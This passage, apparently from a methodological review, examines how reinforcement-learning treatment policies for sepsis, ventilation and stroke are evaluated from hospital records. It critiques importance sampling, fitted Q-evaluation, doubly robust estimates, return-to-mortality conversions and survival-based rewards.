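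3. Fit a new model that predicts these targets from the state and the dose.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 at least as many times as there are steps in a long stay.
5. Average the predictions over the patients' first states, with the policy choosing the dose.

If the only reward is 1 for death and 0 for survival, and the discount factor γ is 1, the result is an estimated death rate. Stopping the calculation too soon makes this estimate too low, because some deaths will not yet have affected the predictions for the first states.

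FQE needs a model flexible enough to represent the true returns, and records that cover the states and doses the policy would lead to. If the model is too simple, its estimates are biased, and Jiang and Li point out that this bias is generally hard to measure from the data. An FQE estimate can look precise even when it is bad, whereas a bad importance-sampling estimate often varies widely from sample to sample.

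Records can include a wide variety of doses and still lack the patient states that a new policy would produce. For example, after two days under a learned policy that restricts fluid, patients would have received far less fluid than nearly anyone in the records, even if doctors occasionally withheld fluid for a single step. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) reports an experiment, outside medicine, that separates coverage of actions from coverage of states. When the records came from a single policy that sometimes randomized its actions, FQE's ranking of new policies had a correlation of −0.04 with the true ranking. With another single-policy set of records, the correlation was −0.33. Both are far below the 0.89 that Tang and Wiens found in their simulator. Records from several different policies gave better coverage, which suggests that hospitals with varied practice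 may be better sources of data than hospitals where everyone follows one protocol.

Differences in severity can also look like a treatment effect in FQE. Rhee estimated that a learned policy would improve disability one year after a stroke by 0.0133, on a scale where one level of disability is worth 0.167. The gain was small but statistically significant (p = 0.001). Rhee then used a model to predict each patient's disability from their condition on arrival and subtracted that prediction from their final reward. The estimated gain became −0.0004.

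In theory, subtracting a number fixed when the patient arrives changes every policy's value by the same amount, so the policy's gain over the doctors should not have changed. Unless training on the new reward produced a much worse policy, most of that gain was an error in the fit. The records covered 35,744 patients, so a small sample is an unlikely explanation.

### Correcting the model with real outcomes

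Doubly robust estimation starts from a model's predictions and uses the recorded outcomes to correct them. Jiang and Li compute it for each patient from the last step back to the first:

Vₜ = V̂(sₜ) + ρₜ × (rₜ + γVₜ₊₁ − Q̂(sₜ, aₜ))

V̂ and Q̂ are the model's predictions for the policy, and ρₜ is the importance ratio at step t. The bracketed term is the difference between what happened and what the model predicted.

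As an example with one decision, suppose the model predicts that 20% of patients would die under the policy, while the truth is 25%. Doctors choose the policy's dose half the time, at random, so the ratio is 2 for a match and 0 otherwise:

| Patient | Share of patients | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Received a different dose | 50% | 20 + 0 | 20% |
| Received the policy's dose and survived | 37.5% | 20 + 2 × (0 − 20) | −20% |
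| Received the policy's dose and died | 12.5% | 20 + 2 × (100 − 20) | 180% |

The results for individual patients are absurd, but their average is 10 − 7.5 + 22.5 = 25%, the true rate. With enough data, the method gives the right answer if either the model or the estimates of the doctors' probabilities are correct, which is why statisticians call it doubly robust. If the records leave out how ill a patient looked, both can be wrong.

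Jiang and Li add that the patients used for the correction must not have been used to learn the policy, a condition that is easy to break. Otherwise, the evaluation gives the policy credit for fitting chance patterns in those patients' records.

Over a long stay, the correction runs short of matching patients, just as importance sampling does. A patient who never matches contributes only the model's prediction, so overly optimistic predictions make the estimate too optimistic. In the sepsis test by Gottesman and colleagues, the learned policy seemed better than the doctors under a weighted doubly robust method, but the advantage disappeared under a weighted method that used no model.

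Pei and colleagues report both kinds of estimate for policies with a reward of 1 for survival and −1 for death. In three of the policies below, a separate value model predicts the long-term results of each dose:

| Policy | Effective sample size, out of 500 | Doubly robust value | FQE value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitates the doctors | 2.46 | −0.481 | 0.583 |
| Picks the best-rated of eight imitated doses | 1.46 | 0.880 | 0.711 |
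| Picks the best-rated of all 25 doses | 1.09 | 0.931 | 0.684 |
| Favours better-rated doses at random | 2.71 | 1.136 | 0.617 |

The value of 1.136 is impossible, because no patient can earn more than 1. The two methods also rank the last three policies in opposite orders. Without discounting, the two values for the imitation policy would correspond to death rates of 74% and 21%. The doubly robust interval for that policy runs from −0.819 to 0.896, which covers almost any death rate. The FQE interval is only 0.570 to 0.597, but it treats the fitted models as fixed and so leaves out the error from fitting them.

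Pei and colleagues propose a policy that uses a language model to suggest doses. They estimate that its value exceeds the doctors' by 0.214, with a 95% interval from 0.091 to 0.300. The estimate had an effective sample size of 1.9, and one patient carried two-thirds of the total weight. They state that the estimated values are not changes in mortality.

### Reading a death rate off a curve

Raghu and colleagues wanted a death rate rather than a return, and in their work on continuous state-space models they proposed a way to convert one into the other. Survival in hospital earned +15 and death −15. Their procedure had five steps:

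1. They learned Q for the doctors' own policy, using the dose that doctors actually gave next instead of the dose with the highest Q.
2. They looked up this expected return for the recorded steps of 3,580 test patients and sorted the results into bins.
3. In each bin, they calculated the proportion that belonged to patients who died. Plotted against expected return, these proportions form the return–mortality curve.
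4. They estimated the average return of each new policy with the doubly robust method.
5. They read off the death rate at that return.

| Policy | Estimated return | Death rate read from the curve |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 9.87 | 13.9% |
| Learned policy | 10.16 | 12.8% |
| Learned policy with a compressed patient state | 10.73 | 11.2% |

The death rate estimated for the doctors' policy is close to the 13.7% of patients who actually died. This is a useful check on the curve, but only for the doctors' policy, because the curve was built from their patients' data.

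The curve adds no evidence that a new policy saves lives. With rewards of ±15 and no discounting, arithmetic alone equates each extra point of return with a 3.3 percentage point drop in mortality. The rise from 9.87 to 10.73 would therefore lower mortality by 2.9 points, close to the 2.7 read from the curve. If the doubly robust return is too high, the estimated death rate will be correspondingly too low. Raghu and colleagues say in one place that this return came from training patients and in another that it came from test patients. Only test patients would satisfy Jiang and Li's condition.

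The curve also may not hold under another policy. Under the doctors' treatment, steps with a high expected return come mostly from patients who were less ill, so the curve largely shows that less ill patients die less often. A new policy might reach the same average return with a different mix of patients. Suppose the death rate is 40% at a return of 5, 14% at 10 and 2% at 15. If half the patients have a return of 5 and half have a return of 15, the average return is 10, for which the curve gives a death rate of 14%, but the actual death rate is 21%.

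The conversion becomes riskier when the reward includes anything besides survival. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning to Optimize Ventilator Settings for Patients on Invasive Mechanical Ventilation*, used a similar curve for a reward that also gave credit for keeping blood pressure and oxygen levels within a target range. In a database of 21,595 patients, they estimated that their policy would keep oxygen in range 58.7% of the time, compared with 47.8% under doctors. That improvement raises the return even if no additional patient survives, and the curve then converts the higher return into a lower estimated death rate.

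The paper estimated a death rate of 12.1% for the policy and 14.3% for the doctors, but it also reported that 18.2% of the same patients died in hospital. The unexplained 3.9-point gap between the doctors' estimated and reported death rates is larger than the policy's estimated benefit of 2.2 points.

### The U-shaped plot

Some researchers skip the value estimate and plot mortality against the gap between the dose doctors gave and the dose the policy recommended. The plot forms a U if mortality is lowest where the gap is zero and rises on both sides. Raghu and colleagues took low mortality at zero as a sign that their policy was valid.

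Gottesman and colleagues drew the same plot for their learned policy, for random doses and for never treating. All three plots had the U shape, and the vasopressor curves were indistinguishable.

Under the never-treat policy, the recommended dose is always zero, so the gap equals the dose the patient received. Deaths rise with the gap because sicker patients receive higher doses.

The other policies look similar because of how researchers group doses into levels. In these records most doses are small and a few are very large, so when each level above zero holds a quarter of the non-zero doses, the lowest three of those levels lie close to zero. Suppose the typical fluid doses at levels 0 to 4 are 0, 50, 200, 500 and 2,000 mL, and a very sick patient receives 3,000 mL. If the policy recommends level 0, 1, 2 or 3, the gap between the dose she received and the recommended dose is 3,000, 2,950,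 2,800 or 2,500 mL, and she appears on the far right of the plot in each case. Only a recommendation of level 4 would move her much closer to zero, with a gap of 1,000 mL.

Liu, Xu and colleagues measured the gap in levels rather than doses, which avoids this distortion. They found a V shape for all three ventilator settings and read it as evidence for their policy. But their policy chose low oxygen and low airway pressure more often than doctors did, so it would tend to disagree with doctors most about patients whose lungs were failing. Those patients are more likely to die whether or not the policy's settings would have helped.

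### What to check before believing an estimate

Several simple checks can expose a bad estimate, and most of them need only a few extra numbers from the researchers:

| Check | Warning sign |
|---|---|
| Effective sample size and largest weight | A few patients carry most of the weight |
| Stay and severity of the patients who carry the weight | They had shorter stays or milder illness than the cohort |
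| Range of possible values | An estimate exceeds the highest possible return |
| Estimate for the doctors' own policy | It misses the death rate that researchers observed |
| Estimates for random doses and for never treating | Either looks as good as the learned policy |
| Estimates from weighting and from a fitted model | They rank the policies differently |
| Separation of patients | The same patients helped to train or choose the policy |

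Rhee suggests an effective sample size of at least 10% of the patients, but the stroke policy's was only 0.21%. The absolute number also matters, since 10% of 500 patients is only 50.

Agreement between two methods is reassuring only if one could be wrong without the other. Pei and colleagues report that FQE agreed with their doubly robust result, but both used the same fitted models, so an error in those models could affect both. It is also not very reassuring when importance sampling reproduces the doctors' death rate. When the policy being evaluated is the estimated clinicians' policy, every ratio is 1, so the match is almost automatic.

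Unrecorded differences between patients are the hardest to check. Researchers sometimes calculate an E-value, which is how strongly an unrecorded factor would have to be linked to both treatment and outcome to explain a result away. The one-year stroke gain vanished when Rhee removed baseline severity from the reward, even though Rhee's approximate calculation gave it an E-value of 11.44, which would normally suggest a robust finding. The E-value does not test for severity that enters through the reward.

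Researchers can also change the policy so that they can evaluate it from the records. Gottesman and colleagues recommend staying close to what doctors already do. For a second hospital, with 571 patients, Pei and colleagues blended each learned policy with their estimate of the doctors' policy. In validation data, they required an effective sample size of at least 10% at every step and allowed no patient more than 10% of the weight. The estimates for the blended policies were smaller than at the first hospital, and the interval for the difference from the doctors included zero.

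## Would rewarding survival itself close the gap?

Rewarding only survival closes one part of the gap. If survival earns +100, death earns −100 and the designer doesn't discount later rewards, the policy with the highest true value is also the one with the fewest deaths. A better lactate level or a steadier blood pressure earns nothing, so it can't make up for extra deaths. Riachi and colleagues describe survival rewards as simpler than SOFA-based ones and less prone to misspecification.

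But researchers still have to estimate a policy's true value from records. Peine, Hallawa and colleagues (2021), in *Development and validation of a reinforcement learning algorithm*, present VentAI, a policy for ventilator settings trained with a ±100 survival reward. In their example, two patients died within 90 days and so received −100 under their doctors' care, while the paper estimates values of +96 and +98 for VentAI's settings. Those positive values are predictions rather than observed outcomes, and rewarding survival does not make them accurate.

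### One outcome for many decisions

Suppose 21% of patients die, and a better dose in one four-hour step would lower this to 20%. Doctors would welcome this, but it raises the average return by only 2 points, while individual patients' returns have a standard deviation of about 81. The algorithm has to find differences of this size among 25 doses in hundreds of states. Riachi and colleagues warn that learning from survival rewards therefore requires more data, and that these rewards make retrospective estimates more variable.

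Deaths that no treatment could have prevented add to the noise. *medR*, the 2026 study of rewards built from potential functions, warns of "superstitious learning", because a robust patient may survive poor treatment and a very sick one may die despite the best care. Such deaths do not by themselves favour any dose. If 10% of the patients in a state will die whatever doctors do, every dose loses the same 20 points. The ranking of doses changes only if those patients tended to receive different doses from the others, which is confounding by indication.

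A survival reward does not remove that confounding. Liu, Greenstein and colleagues (2021), in *Offline reinforcement learning with uncertainty for treatment strategies in sepsis*, used data from 21,189 intensive-care stays and a reward of +1 for discharge and −1 for death. They also estimated the value of a policy that never gives vasopressors and gives at most 100 mL of fluid every four hours. Its value did not differ significantly from that of the doctors' policy.

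Liu, Greenstein and colleagues trace the bias towards less treatment to states that mix sicker and healthier patients, the same problem as in the earlier example of 200 patients. They reduced the mixing by grouping patients by the measurements most closely related to treatment and outcome, but some mixing remained.

They then added an intermediate reward for any fall in the predicted risk of death:

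| | Survival reward only | With predicted risk added |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors' decisions that the algorithm rejected | 69.9% | 64.0% |
| Average fluid recommended per four hours | 485 mL | 419 mL |

The algorithm rejected a decision only if its estimated value was lower than the best option's with 99% confidence. That confidence accounts for random variation between samples of patients but not for confounding, so the table is weak evidence that doctors are wrong most of the time. The policy in the second column is closer to what doctors do, but this doesn't show that it would save more patients.

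### Death in intensive care or death by day 90?

A survival reward needs a set time for counting survivors. Of the MIMIC-III patients Peine and colleagues studied, 11.1% died in hospital and 15.8% died within 90 days, so at least 4.7% left hospital alive and died by day 90. The reward for each of these patients is +100 if it is based on hospital deaths and −100 if it is based on deaths by day 90.

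*medR* argues for counting only deaths in intensive care, because an algorithm can be held accountable only for outcomes it controls. If a patient dies 60 days after discharge, the algorithm may wrongly learn that stabilizing and discharging her was a mistake. This can happen by chance in a small set of records. But late deaths unrelated to treatment, like unpreventable ones, lower the value of every dose equally and add noise.

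Ignoring late deaths causes a different problem if the treatment contributed to them. In this made-up example, generous fluid helps patients through intensive care but damages their organs:

| Deaths per 100 patients | In intensive care | Later, by day 90 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generous fluid | 10 | 7 | 17 |
| Restricted fluid | 12 | 4 | 16 |

A reward that counts only deaths in intensive care favours generous fluid, while one that counts deaths over 90 days favours restricted fluid. The 90-day outcome is noisier, so the algorithm needs many more patients to detect the difference. Using the shorter period reduces the noise but risks a bias that more data can't correct.

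Which deaths the reward counts often depends on what the database records. Peine and colleagues used the American eICU database as a second test, but it doesn't record 90-day deaths, so they used hospital deaths there. VentAI's estimated returns in the two databases were almost the same (83.3 and 84.1), but they measure different outcomes.

Some papers define their outcome over one period but reward survival over another. *Reward Design for Justifiable Sequential Decision-Making* (2024) defines its primary outcome as death within 90 days but gives +15 at discharge, so a patient who goes home and dies on day 60 counts as a success in training. *Learning Optimal Treatment Strategies for Sepsis Using Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) is more consistent, since it uses death in intensive care both as the final outcome and as the basis for its ±25 reward.

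### Replacing the discount with the chance of survival

Nanayakkara (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning For Survival*, builds survival into the objective instead of adding it as a reward. The method starts from the hazard h(s, a), the probability that a patient in state s who receives treatment a dies within the next step. The value of a treatment is then the probability of leaving intensive care alive:

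Q(s, a) = (1 − h(s, a)) × average of max Q(s′, a′)

Q is 1 for a patient who has left alive and 0 for one who has died. If a patient faces a 1%, 5% and then 2% risk of death over three steps before leaving, her Q at the start is 0.99 × 0.95 × 0.98 = 0.92.

This is ordinary Q-learning with a single reward of 1 for leaving alive, except that the chance of surviving each step replaces the fixed discount factor. A long stay therefore lowers the value only if it is dangerous. The hazard also gives the algorithm information about risk at every step, rather than only at the end of the record.

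Nanayakkara compared this method with an ordinary ±1 survival reward on 18,472 patients with sepsis, of whom 1,828 died. In the 24 hours before a death, the ordinary algorithm's values were still high, with a median above 0.75 on a scale from 0 to 1. The new method separated patients who died from those who survived much more clearly. Some of this separation is built in, because Nanayakkara had trained a separate model to predict imminent death and used its output as the hazard.

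The policy treated patients less than doctors did, choosing the lowest level of both fluid and vasopressor in 60% of states, compared with 28% for doctors. Nanayakkara doesn't claim that the policy is better than the doctors' policy.

The values may also be poor estimates of the probability of survival. The average record lasts about 141 hours, so an hourly hazard of 0.07% gives a survival rate of about 91%. If the model overestimated that hazard as 0.7%, the estimated survival rate would fall to 37%. Nanayakkara deliberately trained the hazard model on a sample with a much higher proportion of deaths than the records, which tends to inflate its predictions, and describes no correction for this.

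The learning rule also appears to count deaths twice, once through the hazard and again when a recorded death sets the value to 0. If 10% of patients die in a single step and the rest go home, the value should be 0.9. But survivors' records give 0.9 and the records of patients who died give 0, so the average is 0.81.

Finally, the study left out patients who died in hospital after leaving intensive care, the group for whom survival in intensive care is most misleading.

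### A reward that uses deaths only for selection

*medR* takes deaths out of the training reward altogether. A language model writes the reward from physiological measurements, and the researchers use deaths to decide which version to keep. They tested this on three tasks, all with one-hour steps:

| Task | Database | Patients | What the policy controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis | MIMIC-IV | 7,501 | 25 combinations of fluid and vasopressor |
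| Ventilation | eICU | 2,168 | 18 combinations of airway pressure, oxygen and breath size |
| Continuous dialysis | AmsterdamUMCdb | 857 | Flow rate, from 0 to 60 mL per kg per hour |

For each task, the researchers follow four steps:

1. The language model reads summary statistics, including how strongly each measurement correlates with death, and picks seven measurements. The researchers repeat this, keep the most common choices and check them with clinicians.
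2. The model writes 20 candidate reward functions as computer code.
3. The researchers apply each candidate to the recorded patients. They check how well the total reward tracks survival and stable SOFA scores, whether it avoids giving credit when measurements are old, and whether it favours improvement achieved with low doses.
4. They keep the candidate with the best balance of the three.

Each reward has the form

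r = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) − λC(a)

where Φ is a health score between 0 and 1, C is a charge that rises with the dose, and λ sets the size of the charge. The health score gives less weight to old measurements. It also shrinks as the hours pass, to discourage needlessly long stays.

The first two terms have the form of potential-based shaping, but there is no survival reward for the shaping to preserve. *medR* acknowledges this and proves that the dose charge changes which policy is best. A sample sepsis reward printed in the paper gives reason to doubt that the new best policy saves lives.

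In that sample, the health score halves every 48 hours. Suppose two patients start with the same score. One dies after 12 hours, when her measurements would merit 0.3 without the time adjustment. The other recovers and reaches 0.9 after 72 hours. With γ = 0.99, their final scores contribute

Dies at 12 hours: 0.99¹² × 0.84 × 0.3 = 0.22

Recovers by 72 hours: 0.99⁷² × 0.35 × 0.9 = 0.15

The patient who dies receives more reward, even before counting the dose penalties that the survivor accumulates for another 60 hours. Those penalties are large. Four hours on medium doses of both drugs subtract 1.0, equal to the entire range of the health score. Parts of the printed code are undefined, so the version used in training may differ, but the general formula has no penalty for death that would prevent this.

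The researchers compared the resulting policies with others trained on a survival-only reward (±100), on physiological measurements alone, and on both together. They scored all of them by weighted importance sampling (WIS):

| Policy | Sepsis | Ventilation | Dialysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors | −54.5 | −56.9 | −87.6 |
| Survival-only reward | −45.3 | −31.1 | −35.0 |
| Physiological reward | −13.1 | −25.0 | −39.0 |
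| Both together | −17.7 | −24.3 | −35.6 |
| *medR*, reward written by GPT-4 | −12.4 | −19.0 | −34.7 |

The survival-only policy scored worst of the trained policies on sepsis and ventilation. On dialysis it scored close to the best, and the intervals for all the trained policies overlapped widely. *medR* concludes that rewarding stable physiology gives a more reliable training signal than rewarding survival.

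### What the *medR* scores measure

The researchers calculated the scores in the table without counting deaths, using a reward generated by another language model, DeepSeek-R1, which they had not used in training. This avoids scoring each policy on its own reward, but it still tests the survival-only policy on a goal other than survival. The paper does not print the DeepSeek-R1 reward. If it has the same form as the others, it penalizes every dose, and a policy can score well simply by treating less.

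*medR* reports scores 77.3%, 66.7% and 60.3% higher than the doctors'. These percentages have no clinical meaning. The first describes a rise from −54.5 to −12.4, and adding 100 to every score would make it 93% without changing any treatment.

The estimates may also depend on very few patients. The *medR* sepsis policy chose the same combination of doses as doctors in about 28% of the hours recorded for survivors. If agreement in one hour were independent of the next, only about 1 patient in 380,000 would match the policy for 10 hours in a row. Agreement probably persists from hour to hour, so more patients than that would match. The paper reports no effective sample size, so the 95% interval for the sepsis score, which is only 1.5 points wide, is hard to interpret.

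The other main measure was agreement with the doctors of patients who survived. On sepsis, the survival-only policy agreed with them 25.4% of the time and the *medR* policy 27.7%. The difference is small, and agreement doesn't measure deaths either. Survivors were often less ill and needed less treatment, so a policy that gives low doses will tend to agree with their doctors. Across all ventilated patients, the survival-only policy agreed with doctors slightly more often (21.3%) than the policy trained on both rewards together (20.8%).

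*medR* also objects that rewarding a later outcome introduces hindsight, because the training signal should use only what was known when the doctor decided. This confuses the reward with the state, which is the information the policy uses to choose a dose. The state must exclude future information, but the purpose of a reward is to judge the dose by what happened afterwards.

Tan and colleagues used the same algorithm, network design and settings for every reward, which makes their comparison useful. Their mortality results, described earlier, were nearly the same for the survival-only reward and the learned one. This evidence is also observational, but it concerns deaths, and it does not show that survival-only training in particular failed.

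A fairer test of *medR* would score every policy by estimated survival on the same held-out patients. The survival-only policy might still score worse, because training on a noisy reward can produce a policy that does poorly even on that reward.

### A stroke policy whose gain disappeared

Even a reward based on real outcomes can produce a misleading gain. Rhee studied drugs that prevent blood clots after a stroke, using records of 44,894 patients admitted to 20 South Korean hospitals from 2018 onwards. The policy chooses among six drug strategies twice, soon after admission and at discharge.

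Most of the standard reward is the patient's disability three months later, on a scale from 0 (no symptoms) to 6 (death):

r = −disability / 6 − 0.3 if the patient died + 0.1 if disability is 0 or 1

The reward is therefore −1.3 for a death and +0.1 for a full recovery. A smaller intermediate reward tracks changes in stroke severity over the first day, but about 80% of records lack the measurement needed to calculate it.

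Rhee tested 14 rewards, six of which are central to the analysis. One of these subtracts 0.2 if the patient's stroke worsens substantially within 72 hours. Others use a separate model to predict disability from the patient's recorded characteristics and subtract that prediction, so they reward the policy only when the outcome is better than expected. The model explains 70% of the variation in disability.

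For each reward, Rhee trained a new policy and used fitted Q-evaluation (FQE) to estimate its gain over the doctors:

| Reward | Estimated gain | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | +0.0069 | 0.048 |
| With penalty for early worsening | +0.0101 | 0.0002 |
| Disability minus predicted disability | +0.0033 | 0.132 |
| Predictions subtracted from both disability and early worsening | +0.0025 | 0.291 |

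The largest gain is only 6% of one level of disability, and it was no longer distinguishable from zero once Rhee subtracted both predictions. Before that subtraction, its p-value was 0.0002, which would persuade many readers and remains significant after correcting for testing 14 rewards.

Rhee calls the problem "reward-embedded confounding". Severity on arrival affects both the doctors' choices and later disability, so a reward based on disability can make the effect of severity look like an effect of treatment.

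To locate the problem, Rhee used a factorial test, which changes two parts of the reward separately and in combination:

| Estimated gain | No penalty for early worsening | With the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Original disability reward | +0.0069 | +0.0101 |
| Predicted disability subtracted | +0.0033 | −0.0065 |

Subtracting the prediction lowers the gain by 0.0036 in the first column and 0.0166 in the second, an average of 0.0101 (p = 0.001). The policy in the bottom right corner appears to do worse than the doctors. Rhee concludes that severity in the disability reward more than accounts for the apparent gain. The paper describes the second factor as a comparison of the original penalty with an adjusted one, but its reported average effect and interaction match the four rewards shown here.

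### Why did the gain shrink?

As with the one-year result described earlier, subtracting a prediction based only on the patient's condition on arrival should not change a policy's gain over the doctors. The drop in Rhee's three-month estimates therefore needs another explanation.

When Rhee subtracted predicted disability from the three-month reward, the reward also lost its extra penalty for death and its bonus for a good recovery. The penalty for a death was 1.3 in the standard reward and is 1 in the new one, before the prediction is subtracted. Some of the change could come from these differences in what is rewarded.

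It cannot explain the whole pattern. The rewards behind the estimates of −0.0065 and +0.0025 treat disability and death identically. They differ only by the predicted chance of early worsening, so every policy should have the same gain over the doctors under both, and both should favour the same policy. Yet the estimates differ by 0.0090, nearly as much as the original gain of 0.0101. Rhee reports a p-value of 0.279 for this difference, although the intervals around the two estimates imply a value of about 0.06 or less.

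Rhee trained a new policy under each reward, so the estimates compare different policies as well as different rewards. The effective sample size was 0.21% of patients for the standard policy and 2.5% for the one trained after subtracting predicted disability. The reward used to score a policy does not affect this number, so the two policies must have recommended noticeably different treatment. Rhee does not report scores for one fixed policy under both rewards, which would have isolated the estimation error, or for both policies under one reward, which would have shown the effect of retraining.

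With the original reward, the FQE model has to predict large differences in disability between patients to find a tiny treatment effect. If its errors in handling severity differ between drugs, even small ones can look like a treatment benefit. Subtracting the prediction removes most of the differences between patients, so the later estimate may be more accurate.

**Severity missing from the state.** The prediction model used 743 features and the policy's state only 421. If some of the missing features influenced the doctors' choices, the original estimate was confounded, and subtracting the prediction could correct part of the error. The earlier example of 200 patients and one vasopressor shows how. Suppose the state leaves out severity, but a separate model predicts a 14% risk of death for the less sick patients and 63% for the sicker ones, which are their actual death rates under the doctors:

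| | Never give the drug | Doctors' policy | Apparent effect of never giving it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate without severity | 27% die | 38.5% die | 11.5 fewer deaths per 100 |
| Deaths above the predicted number | 3.2 per 100 | 0 per 100 | 3.2 more deaths per 100 |
| Truth | 45% die | 38.5% die | 6.5 more deaths per 100 |

The 100 untreated patients were mostly less sick, so the model predicted only 23.8 deaths among them, but 27 occurred. Subtracting the prediction reverses the wrong conclusion, though it recovers only half of the true harm. If the state had included severity, the first estimate would have been correct and the subtraction would have changed nothing. The mistake is therefore in the estimate, not in choosing disability or death as the goal.

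All of this assumes that the prediction uses only what was known on arrival. Rhee describes the features that way, but an appendix suggests that some may have been recorded after treatment. To build the state, Rhee removed disability at discharge, length of stay and similar variables from a list of 749 features. For the prediction model, the paper mentions removing only six treatment indicators from the same list. If the model did use disability at discharge, subtracting its prediction would also remove any benefit that early treatment had produced by then.

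Rhee acknowledges that the subtraction may hide some real benefit and estimates the loss at no more than 27%. One check added an artificial treatment effect to the three-month outcomes and measured how much of it remained after the subtraction. This check would not reveal the discharge problem, because the artificial effect changed disability at three months but not at discharge.

Rhee's second method, which uses one model to predict outcomes with a statin and another to predict them without, has a similar weakness as a check. Its estimated benefit of statins fell by 75%, from 0.0355 to 0.0088, after the same subtraction of a baseline prediction. But this method also compares predictions for patients with the same baseline features, so the subtraction should not have changed its estimate either.

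Rhee acknowledges other limits. Nearly all the features (98.3%) stay the same between the two decisions, so the study hardly tests treatment over time. The patients came from large Korean hospitals that follow guidelines closely, which leaves little room for a policy to improve on doctors. About 4,900 patients had no three-month outcome, and their strokes were more severe on arrival. The study also cannot rule out gains smaller than about 4% of one disability level.

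Disability may also be the wrong outcome for judging these drugs, which mainly prevent further strokes. In a separate analysis, Rhee found no significant reduction in repeat ischemic strokes (those caused by a blocked vessel) for any treatment, but linked a combination of two antiplatelet drugs to 0.5 fewer deaths per 100 patients (p = 0.019). That link was one of 12 comparisons and could reflect confounding, but whether a treatment appeared to help again depended on the outcome measured.

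The subtraction could still be useful with a survival reward. A designer could give 1 for survival and 0 for death, then subtract the patient's predicted chance of survival on arrival. The best policy would stay the same, and the algorithm would no longer have to learn from scratch that sicker patients die more often. The prediction must use only information from before treatment, and it cannot correct for unrecorded signs of illness.

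## Do policies keep their ranking when mortality is the measure?

Few published comparisons can be used to tell whether policies keep their ranking when mortality is the measure, because most death rates reported for learned policies are returns that researchers have converted into percentages. The conversion keeps the policies in the same order regardless of how patients would fare under them. A few studies instead count deaths among recorded patients. Their rankings can differ from the ranking by return, but confounding by indication can also cause the difference.

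### What the AI Clinician's results claimed

In 2018 Komorowski and colleagues claimed that the value of the AI Clinician's treatment, measured as return, was on average reliably higher than that of the doctors' treatment. They also claimed that, in a large separate group of patients, mortality was lowest where the doctors' doses matched the AI Clinician's.

To support the claim about value, they sorted the MIMIC-III records into states in 500 ways and computed a policy for each. They scored the policies by weighted importance sampling (WIS) on held-out patients and kept the one with the highest 95% lower bound. They then scored that policy on 79,073 admissions in eRI, a second American database. With a reward of +100 for survival and −100 for death, its median value there was 84.5, compared with 56.9 for the doctors.

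The approximation given earlier turns these values into death rates. The discount factor was 0.99, and stays in MIMIC-III averaged about 14 steps:

| Policy | Estimated value | Death rate with 14-step stays | Death rate if discounting had no effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 56.9 | 17% | 22% |
| AI Clinician | 84.5 | 1.4% | 8% |

The 17% for doctors is close to the 16.4% of eRI patients who died in hospital, so the conversion seems reasonable. For the AI Clinician, the conversion implies that adjusting two treatments would prevent more than nine in ten deaths, or more than half even in the last column. The estimate more likely depends on patients who had short stays or were less ill.

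Estimates like this get repeated without their caveats. *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* (2023), a study of how clinicians respond to treatment recommendations, says models such as the AI Clinician could cut sepsis mortality from around 13% to around 5%. It cites an earlier work for the figures but does not mention in that passage that the AI Clinician had been evaluated only on records. Komorowski and colleagues stress this limit and describe the system as nowhere near ready to recommend doses directly to patients.

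### Re-examinations of the AI Clinician

The original paper also scored a policy of never giving either treatment. In *Does the “Artificial Intelligence Clinician” learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, Jeter, Josef and colleagues (2019) pointed out that this policy beat the doctors in most of the 500 models. They took this as a sign of a flaw in the model of patients or the evaluation.

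Komorowski and colleagues replied that WIS uses only the healthiest patients to evaluate a policy of never treating, which also explains Gottesman and colleagues' similar result. They added that the AI Clinician's own score could not have the same cause, because the AI Clinician gives more vasopressor than doctors do. This is a good answer to the claim that the policy had learned to withhold treatment, but it doesn't show which patients have the most weight in the policy's estimate.

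Very few patients' records probably carry much weight in the evaluation. The researchers softened the policy so that it gave the recommended dose 99% of the time and shared the remaining 1% among the other 24 combinations. If doctors were equally likely to choose the recommended dose or another one, a single departure from the recommendation would divide a patient's weight by about 2,400. Komorowski and colleagues also report in their reply that in 513 of the 750 states, more than 5% of patients received the recommended dose. They offer this as evidence of safety, since the policy mostly avoids treatments that doctors almost never use. But in the other 237 states, at most 5% of patients received the recommended dose, so long records will seldom match the policy throughout.

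Jeter and colleagues also argued that the algorithm could "game the system" by disagreeing with doctors about the hardest cases, so that those deaths would barely count against it. The argument is wrong about training, because the algorithm learned from a model of how patients move between states and the researchers applied importance sampling only afterwards. But the researchers also used importance sampling to pick the best of 500 policies, which could favour one that disagrees with doctors about patients who die.

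Jeter and colleagues built their own version of the AI Clinician from 5,366 patients who had all received both treatments, 40% of whom died. Their best policy had a value of 40, which they converted into a death rate of roughly 30%. Yet for one patient, the policy recommended no treatment during long periods when her mean arterial pressure was below 65 mmHg. Komorowski and colleagues objected that this was a single hand-picked patient, and that the recommendations came from a different model trained on a different group. The objection is fair, so the case is weak evidence about the AI Clinician itself, but it still shows that a policy can have a high estimated value, and a low death rate calculated from it, while recommending doses that few doctors would accept.

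Jeter and colleagues found a different problem with the claim about matching doses when they compared the plots of mortality against dose gap in the two databases. In MIMIC-III, mortality nearly doubled among patients who received up to 1.2 litres less fluid than the AI Clinician recommended, but in eRI the same shortfall made no visible difference.

Komorowski and colleagues attribute some of this to noise, since the MIMIC-III test set had only 3,417 patients, and some to real uncertainty about whether restricting fluid is harmful. They also acknowledge that the plot averages the gap over a patient's stay, so a patient who received a litre too much and later a litre too little counts as a perfect match. When they plotted the total absolute difference instead, the pattern changed. Neither version removes the effect of severity, which produced a U-shaped plot even for random doses in the test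 by Gottesman and colleagues.

The reply includes one direct check against deaths. When Komorowski and colleagues simulated patients under the doctors' policy, 22.47% died, compared with 22.5% in the records. (The original paper gives 18.9% for 90-day mortality in MIMIC-III, and the reply does not explain the difference.) The agreement shows that the model can reproduce ordinary care, but it provides much less evidence about the AI Clinician's policy, which often recommends doses that doctors seldom gave.

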